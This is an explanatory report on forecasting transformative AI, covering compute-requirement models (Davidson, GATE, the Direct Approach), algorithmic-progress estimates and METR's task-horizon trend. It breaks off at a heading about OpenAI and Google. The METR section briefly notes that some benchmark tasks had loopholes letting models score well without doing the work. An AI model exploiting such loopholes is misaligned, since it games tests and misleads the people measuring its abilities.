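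To get the lower requirement, Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had an effective compute of about 10^27 FLOP. Under Davidson's settings, automating 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1%. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, about 1/5,000 of Davidson's figure.

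He calls this the more debatable of his two changes. He based the 2.5% on interviews with AI researchers and on tests in which AI matched people on research tasks lasting half an hour to a few hours. Neither measures a share of all research. The gap is still Davidson's guess, so the new requirement combines two rough estimates.

Crox also expected growth to slow as training runs became too expensive. In his central scenario, physical compute grows about fourfold a year at first, slowing to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, while the yearly gain from algorithms falls from threefold to 2.25-fold. This gives full automation in 2027 or 2028. His conservative scenario gives 2035, and his aggressive one gives the end of 2026, which was clearly too early. The "around 2030" that Alexander and others quote is the mean of the three dates.

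The AI Futures Project likewise says that updated versions of Davidson's model give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It adds that Epoch AI's GATE, which has a similar structure, gives 2034 with its median inputs. All the models build on the same framework and similar data, so these results are not independent confirmation.

### How the choice of task changes the measurement

The threefold yearly gain comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared the performance of hundreds of language models with the computation and data used to train them. They estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of 2.8 a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly factor is 1.5 to 64.

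A forecaster first has to decide what level of performance to hold fixed. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) measured how quickly the computation needed for image classification fell at different levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy to match | Months to halve the computation |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

Progress looks faster when the target is harder. This gives only limited support to Alexander's view that Cotra's figure was low because matching AlexNet had become easy, since estimates differ even for that easy task. Near AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, Erdil and Besiroglu found a halving time of under eight months, compared with 16 months in Cotra's source.

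The last row is also hard to take literally. Halving the computation needed every 0.7 months would make algorithms about 250,000 times more efficient in a year. Few models had reached 88% accuracy, and when a few models are released close together, a small difference in their computation looks like enormous yearly progress.

### Selection bias

Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve steadily over time and that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how the second assumption can make their estimate of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

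If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The statistical analysis measures only the data, so it attributes the whole advantage to data. It therefore overestimates how much of the improvement over the years came from growing datasets and underestimates how much came from algorithms. The opposite happens if developers with better algorithms use less data because they can beat their competitors without it. More data then seems to help less than it does, and the analysis attributes too much of the improvement to algorithms.

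In a simplified form of the analysis, the rate of algorithmic progress is a ratio:

rate of progress = yearly improvement at a fixed amount of data / improvement from more data

An error in the bottom figure therefore changes the result. Whitfill simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The analysis estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much algorithms differ between developers, which he had to assume.

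Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a value of about 0.37 for the benefit of more data, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, they would have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, and algorithms would be improving by only about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

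### Gains that appear only at large scale

Effective compute multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models with and without various improvements. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half, and their combined efficiency gain was smaller than the product of their individual gains.

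They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of training run that the trend among notable models implies for 2023. They estimated a total gain from algorithms of about 3,400 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The total has three parts:

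- The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and training data, following DeepMind's Chinchilla study, contributed 3.7.
- Everything else contributed 2.6.

The first two gains depend on training scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ones in ever larger training runs. The measured rate also depends on which architecture is the baseline. A series of growing modern transformers seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it has a constant twofold advantage over a standard transformer, which gives a growth rate of zero.

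The growth rates in the table are therefore not independent. If developers stop enlarging their training runs, much of the gain from algorithms may stop too. Crox slowed algorithmic progress at half the rate it slowed physical computation, which may be too little.

The evidence for this is still weak. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), notes that the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs less than 10^17, so the conclusions extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found too few suitable existing models at different scales to test whether algorithmic progress depends on scale.

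Scale does not seem to be the whole explanation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the efficiency of reaching GPT-2's performance rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this gain comes from replacing LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the remaining improvements had given transformers only about a tenfold gain by 2023. Progress after 2023 and better data may explain part of the difference.

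### How far the date depends on the estimate

Epoch AI's review lists central estimates for language models ranging from 3 to 20 times a year. Its author, who worked on the 2024 study, now guesses about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He calls Whitfill's objection to his earlier work potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The table shows what several of these rates imply for the 12 orders of magnitude in the earlier example, if physical computation grows 3.6 times a year.

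| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 times | Whitfill's ninefold correction, taken literally | 19.7 |
| 1.3 times | Cotra and Davidson's assumption | 17.9 |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 13.7 |
| 3 times | Rate in Crox's rerun | 11.7 |
| 10 times | Best guess in Epoch AI's review | 7.7 |

Whitfill's correction would cancel most of the revision, but it is the least certain figure in the table. The other recent estimates all imply a shorter wait than Cotra and Davidson assumed. A tenfold gain would bring the date to late 2027, counting from 2020.

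That figure may not be the right one for this purpose. The review attributes much of the progress to better data, including text written by other AI models. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation, a large efficiency gain if one ignores the computation that went into the larger model. But distillation cannot make the first AI at a new level of ability arrive sooner, because there is not yet a better model to imitate.

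Estimates based on training computation may also miss progress that happens after training. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* attributes much of the recent speed-up to models that spend more computation on each answer. It notes that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. One commenter replied that the extra computation per answer had brought a nearly free gain of about two years, but that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person. Davidson's model did allow for this effect by letting longer thinking replace some training.

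Davidson allowed for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but automated researchers might also need ever larger training runs to benefit from what they discover, which would weaken the loop in his model too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without further growth in computing power or human labour only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

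## Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. "Endogenous" means that the model itself determines investment, by calculating how much it would be worth spending on AI. In Davidson's model, spending grows at rates he chose in advance. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out the equations in *GATE* and kept a compute requirement based on Cotra's comparisons with the brain.

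### From investment to effective compute

The simulation starts in 2025 and advances one year at a time. Each year an imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, divides the world's output between consumption and investment. Investment can go into ordinary capital, AI hardware (including chip factories and data centres), research on better chips, or research on better algorithms. The planner chooses the division that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time, weighting each year's benefit about 5% less than the previous year's.

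Epoch AI models the cost of expanding the stock of AI hardware as rising with the fourth power of the rate of expansion, compared with the square for ordinary capital. One reason for the steeper increase is that a chip factory typically takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. Hardware also loses about 30% of its capacity each year, a figure based on how often processors in the Titan supercomputer failed.

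Research makes hardware and algorithms more efficient. For algorithms, the default equation is:

yearly growth in efficiency = θ × *S*^(−0.32) × *R*^0.14

*S* is efficiency relative to 2025, *R* is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that makes the starting growth rate match the present one. Doubling spending raises the growth rate by about 10%, while doubling efficiency lowers it by about 20% because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth slows further as efficiency approaches a ceiling.

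In GATE, efficiency initially grows 1.7-fold a year, much less than the threefold rate Epoch AI's researchers had measured for language models. Epoch AI explains in its documentation that progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. Cotra made much the same adjustment in 2020.

GATE's default ceiling on algorithmic efficiency is 10^4 times the 2025 level, a figure Epoch AI calls highly speculative. It is based mainly on the past decade, in which algorithms improved by about that much. A comparison with human learning suggests that a 10^12-fold improvement may be possible, and a theoretical argument about image classification suggests 10^10. The paper allows ceilings from 50 to 10^8, whereas the current documentation allows 100 to 10^12.

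### Training AI and running it

The planner also splits effective compute between training AI and running it. The training share determines which tasks AI can do, and the rest determines how many "digital workers" are available for each task.

In GATE, a digital worker uses 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The lower figure is an estimate based on early software for reading printed characters. The higher one comes from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, which Epoch AI raised by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient. GATE starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, which would support only 10,000 workers on the hardest task even if AI could already do it.

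As in Davidson's model, longer thinking can replace some training. By default, using 100 times as much computation to run the AI is worth a training run ten times as large. The planner can increase this computation up to 100,000-fold, so a training run can count as up to 10^2.5, or about 316, times larger. If a task calls for ten times as much training as the AI has had, each digital worker takes 100 times as much computation to run.

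### The automation curve

GATE converts compute into the share of tasks that AI can automate:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log10 *C* − log10 *C*start) / (log10 *C*full − log10 *C*start)

*C* is the effective compute of the largest training run, multiplied by 316 to allow for longer thinking. *C*full is the effective compute required to automate every task, by default 10^36.5 FLOP. When *C* is below *C*start, the share of tasks automated stays at 10%, roughly the share that Epoch AI thinks machines already perform.

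*C*start depends on what Epoch AI calls the FLOP gap fraction. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude below the requirement. By default, automation happens over the last 55% of that gap, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, so *C*start is about 10^30.6 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute beyond that automates another 15% of tasks.

| Largest training run (effective FLOP) | Value after longer thinking | Share of tasks automated |
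|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 10^30.5 | 10% |
| 10^30 | 10^32.5 | 39% |
| 10^32 | 10^34.5 | 70% |
| 10^33 | 10^35.5 | 85% |
| 10^34 | 10^36.5 | 100% |

Full automation in GATE takes a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP, not the 10^36.5 that Epoch AI lists as the training requirement. Comparisons with Cotra's or Davidson's figures need to account for this difference.

Automation raises output, but the tasks left to people limit the increase. With GATE's default settings, the economy's effective labour would rise 2.9-fold if AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks and no displaced worker changed jobs. It would rise about 34-fold if AI did 90% of tasks, so much of the gain comes as automation nears completion. Higher output then pays for more investment in AI, which automates more tasks.

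### Where the requirement comes from

Epoch AI describes GATE's default of 10^36.5 FLOP as a "rough central estimate" from Cotra's report and considers values from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible. The default has not changed since GATE's release.

It is unclear how Epoch AI arrived at the number. The median of Cotra's combined distribution is closer to 10^35 FLOP, and neither the paper nor the documentation explains the difference. GATE's milestone is more demanding than Cotra's because it requires AI to be able to do every economically useful task, including physical work. That could justify a higher compute requirement, but Epoch AI does not make this argument.

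The dates also seem mismatched. Cotra estimated the compute TAI would require with 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. Five years of algorithmic progress should have lowered the requirement. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the requirement would fall 243-fold, from 10^36.5 to about 10^34. At the slower rate Cotra assumed, it would fall only about fourfold. Epoch AI doesn't mention adjusting for this.

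The AI Futures Project's objection to brain comparisons also applies to GATE. Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence for the FLOP gap is weak. It assumes that AI will start to automate noticeably more of the economy after about another decade of growth in training compute.

### Results with the default settings

Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. In the model, most of this spending comes before AI earns much, because the model's planner knows how valuable full automation will be. During automation, the world economy grows by roughly 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%.

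According to the launch post, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns from research on chips and algorithms. The post gives no year for full automation. The 2034 date, for AGI with median parameters, comes from the AI Futures Project.

With the default settings, GATE's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which is far more than actual investment. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and recommends treating the results as qualitative. Starting with too much investment also means that the model's date for full automation is probably too early, even if the compute requirement it assumes is correct.

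### How the date depends on the requirement

Epoch AI lists the requirement and the FLOP gap among the parameters that matter most, and says it plans to publish an analysis of how they affect the results. To grow from 5 × 10^25 to 10^34 effective FLOP in the nine years to 2034, the largest training run must grow by an average of roughly 0.92 orders of magnitude a year, or about 8.4-fold. The table applies that average to other requirements to give illustrative dates, which do not come from running GATE.

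| Requirement (FLOP) | Point at which automation starts to rise | Approximate date of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 2030 |
| 10^35 | 10^29.9 | 2032 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10^30.6 | 2034 |
| 10^38 | 10^31.2 | 2035–36 |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 2039 |

At this pace, each order of magnitude added to the compute requirement delays full automation by about 13 months. It delays the start of automation by less than half as much, because the FLOP gap is a fixed fraction of the distance to the full requirement. A higher requirement therefore lengthens the period in which AI does some but not all of the world's work.

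The later dates in the table are probably too early. Better algorithms can contribute at most a factor of 10,000, so a run of 10^34 effective FLOP needs at least 10^30 physical FLOP, about 20,000 times the largest run at the start of 2025. A requirement of 10^41 would need more than 10^34 physical FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the limit for training runs on modern hardware is between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, because part of the training has to happen in sequence and beyond that size adding more chips no longer speeds it up enough. The GATE paper discusses this limit, but the model does not include it. Even the default requirement could exceed it.

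John Crox's revised requirement for Davidson's model, about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, is just below the bottom of GATE's range. If he is right, Epoch AI's default is more than 10,000 times too high.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI had already developed a way to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI without basing the estimate on the human brain. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, released in 2023, starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and the amount of its training data. The researchers asked how much training a model would need before its scientific writing became practically indistinguishable from a human scientist's. They assumed that such a model would be as good at science as the scientist, and that AI able to do science would transform the world.

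In Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, a research group explains the test as a game. A judge reads text without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it, and stops when 90% sure. The longer this takes, the better the AI. The requirement depends on two quantities:

- The first is how much text the judge must need before the AI counts as transformative. Epoch AI's 80% range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and an average scientific paper has about 5,600.
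- The second is how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one who uses every clue. Epoch AI's median is 53 times as much, which it calls perhaps its most subjective estimate.

The central values give a rough idea of the requirement. The middle of the first range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 21,000 tokens, so an ideal judge would need about 400. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes evidence worth ln 9, or 2.2, on the logarithmic scale that the scaling law uses. Each token must therefore give away no more than 2.2/400, or 0.0055. In the scaling law, this is how far the model's prediction error may exceed the lowest error possible:

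excess error = 306/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, and the combination of *N* and *D* that reaches 0.0055 with the least compute takes about 10^34 FLOP.

Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, since AI might learn to do science without first learning to imitate scientists perfectly. It therefore reduces each estimate's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size. This turns 10^34 FLOP into about 10^31.5, roughly 1/100,000 of GATE's default. Epoch AI also lowers the probability of compute requirements that developers had already reached without producing TAI. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *A proposed method for forecasting AI* used this type of reasoning to reach a similar conclusion, with a central estimate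 of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP and a hard upper bound of about 10^40.

With projections for spending, chips and algorithms, the Direct Approach gives TAI a 57% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050. The median is 2029, but the 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch AI revised the model several times in its first year. In July 2023 it added the adjustment for the upper bound and replaced an internal poll on algorithmic progress with measurements from computer vision. In October it raised its growth rates for investment and algorithms. In January 2024 it stopped assuming that TAI would certainly arrive this century.

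The early median depends heavily on guesses. When Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for the two quantities, the median moved up to a few decades later. It could not move much earlier, because the model already accounts for TAI not having arrived. Epoch AI's researchers also tried to reproduce the scaling law in 2024 and found inconsistencies in the data DeepMind presented.

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) expected slower growth in investment and algorithms. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model still implies TAI by 2070 when it uses their figures, but these forecasters gave that outcome a probability below 20%. Their growth rates alone cannot explain so large a gap, so most of them presumably did not believe this much compute would be enough.

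The two approaches are hard to compare exactly because GATE requires AI to do physical work, while the Direct Approach requires only scientific writing. But the Direct Approach uses a scaling law measured on AI systems. Epoch AI returned to Cotra's anchors for GATE in 2025, and results from AI systems can't easily confirm or refute the requirement it chose.

### Investors who know the future

By default, GATE's investors are certain that AI will eventually automate every task, and they know how much compute it will take. This is the main reason for the enormous early investment. An optional setting makes them unsure how far automation can go. In Epoch AI's example, they start with a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that there is no limit. Once AI has automated more than half of all tasks, the first possibility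 is ruled out. The documentation splits its 50% equally between the other two, which gives 55% and 45%, while the formula in the paper keeps them in proportion, which gives 60% and 40%.

With this setting, investors spend less and automation comes later. AI still reaches the highest level investors considered possible, so they can be too cautious but never too optimistic. A user who thinks some tasks can never be automated has to lower the maximum for the whole simulation. According to Epoch AI, the path up to the maximum is usually similar whatever the maximum is, as long as it is high enough.

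The social planner is another idealisation. Real companies do not receive all the benefits of their research, so they invest less in it than would be best for everyone. GATE has an option to reduce research investment to account for this, but it does not represent competition between companies.

Several omissions probably make the date too early:

- GATE has no separate limit on training data, which may be scarce for tasks that involve physical experiments.
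- AI can replace people in physical work without robots or other equipment.
- Laws do not reserve any work for people. Erdil and colleagues mention lawyers and judges as examples they may add later.
- The list of tasks is fixed, so people cannot move into new kinds of work that automation creates.

In the other direction, GATE leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make the economy grow faster.

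The software can also fail to find the best plan, because it improves an initial guess step by step and may stop at a plan that is only better than similar ones. Epoch AI advises users who get surprising results to change the inputs slightly and see whether the results change a lot. The program also compares its answer with simpler plans, but the published paper still contains an unfilled drafting note about how this problem is avoided.

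### What Epoch AI's researchers expect

Epoch AI warns that GATE's results are not its own forecasts, and the project's history supports this. Ege Erdil started GATE and developed the first version, but in a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, he gave a median of 40 years for automating remote jobs, or about 2063. That is nearly 30 years after GATE's date for automating everything, including physical work. At the average pace used above, even the highest requirement in GATE's range would be met before 2063, so his forecast probably depended on obstacles that GATE leaves out.

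The Direct Approach also did not endorse its own median of 2029. It concluded only that, if current trends continued, AI would probably have dramatic effects on science and the economy "within several decades". Epoch AI's published models have therefore given earlier dates than some of its researchers were willing to endorse.

More recent evidence from Epoch AI concerns what AI can do at work, not when it will automate the economy. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One research institute's tasks are a small sample of the economy, but they are done on computers, which should make them easier for AI to take over than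 physical jobs.

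## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

METR introduced the task horizon in March 2025 as a way to track AI progress without comparing AI to the brain or estimating training compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explained that it chose to measure task length because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing single steps.

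Forecasters soon adopted METR's measure as their starting point. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure, the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's calculation relates what finished models can do to their release dates, and it does not use compute. Cotra's "horizon length", by contrast, is a property of training and helps to set her compute requirement.

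### Timing people and testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the full paper, used 170 tasks from three collections:

- Sixty-six take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick out the shell script from four file names.
- Ninety-seven, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. A nine-minute example is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
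- Seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

METR hired software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

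Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For tasks with a continuous score, METR set a threshold based on human performance and counted any score below it as a failure.

### From a fitted curve to a horizon

AI models fail more often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

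Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which its probability of success is one half), and *β* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

In practice, a statistics program fits the curve as a straight line relating the logarithm of the odds of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Suppose it returns this line, with invented numbers and *t* in minutes:

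ln(odds of success) = 4.04 − 0.86 × ln *t*

At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and ln 1 is 0, so ln *t* = 4.04/0.86 = 4.70 and the 50% horizon is 110 minutes. At an 80% chance, the odds are 4 to 1 and ln 4 is 1.39, so ln *t* = (4.04 − 1.39)/0.86 = 3.08 and the 80% horizon is about 22 minutes. The same model would succeed on 95% of four-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks.

An AI with a 50% horizon of a given length may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and AI agents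 usually finish several times faster than people.

### The seven-month doubling time

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter and doubled every 204 days.

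Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any one model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks would lengthen every model's horizon together. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports them. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times never moved the doubling time by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's contractors failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and METR left the failed attempts out when it calculated task lengths. Counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a practice that could also change the doubling time.

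Kwa and colleagues also extrapolate the trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. AI would reach that horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the long-run trend continued, and probably by the end of 2027 if growth continued at the faster rate seen since 2024. They chose a month partly because new employees typically start to be useful after about that long.

### Time Horizon 1.1

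In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, for a total of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. METR also moved to different testing software, which had little effect on the results.

The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones.

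| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | 95% interval for new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The estimated doubling time for growth since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks part of the change probably comes from the new tasks having a slightly different mix of difficulty.

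The choice of which years to extrapolate affects a forecast more than the revision does. The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about five doublings from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Date of one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
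| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

### When the tasks ran out

METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. If a model completes most of the long tasks, few remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

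This happened almost at once, and it was one reason Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, did not take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR does not try to measure every release, and its page then listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon.

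METR released harder tasks on 20 November 2026, with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

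### Why growth may have sped up

One explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards correct answers. Developers began using it on a large scale around 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post published after the January revision, argues that developers could expand it quickly because it used only a small part of their computing power. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can do ten times as much and spend only 9% more in total. Once it takes up half, doing ten times as much multiplies the total budget by 5.5.

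*METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that the doubling time will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months makes horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, and AI would keep that gain after the slowdown.

The pattern of progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. But horizons don't simply grow with the amount of reinforcement learning. Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that developers had greatly expanded its use without producing a very large jump. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025.

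The other explanation is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. An AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working, so going from one-week to two-week tasks may require less improvement than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that the horizon of an artificial general intelligence could be infinite. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the horizon would pass every finite length within 20 months. If every doubling took four months, the horizon would be only 32 times longer after 20 months.

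METR's data does not settle the matter so far. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic (superexponential) one, but most of those results came before the speed-up. Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice Opus 4.5's after two and a half months, but the margin of error is wide enough to fit either explanation. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one reader pointed out that 80% horizons had returned to roughly their old growth rate after o3, which would support the prediction of a slowdown. Others suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons.

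Part of the speed-up may also come from measuring difficulty in human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, when growth seemed to accelerate. This can't explain all of the speed-up, because the horizon then rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling about every 113 days.

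*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units known to represent equal gains in ability. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. An exponential rise in task length therefore need not mean an exponential rise in capability. Forecasters can still extrapolate the horizon, but they also need to know what an AI with a given horizon could do.

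### From METR's tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved about as fast on both. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

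METR's estimate also depends on whose time it measures. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore compares a two-hour task in its set to two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

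AI's time horizon is much longer on some software tasks than on METR's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026, covers programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It estimates that the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. The AI can write tests and keep checking its work against them for as long as needed, so a mistake rarely ruins the project.

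He tried this on two programming projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work, though the code was low quality. On a hard AI research task, it made only a few days to just over a week of progress, mainly because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. He believes that growth on the easily checked tasks is already superexponential, but that little AI research is of this kind because experiments are expensive and their results need interpretation. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimated the horizon at a third to a half of METR's.

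### The figures from OpenAI and Google

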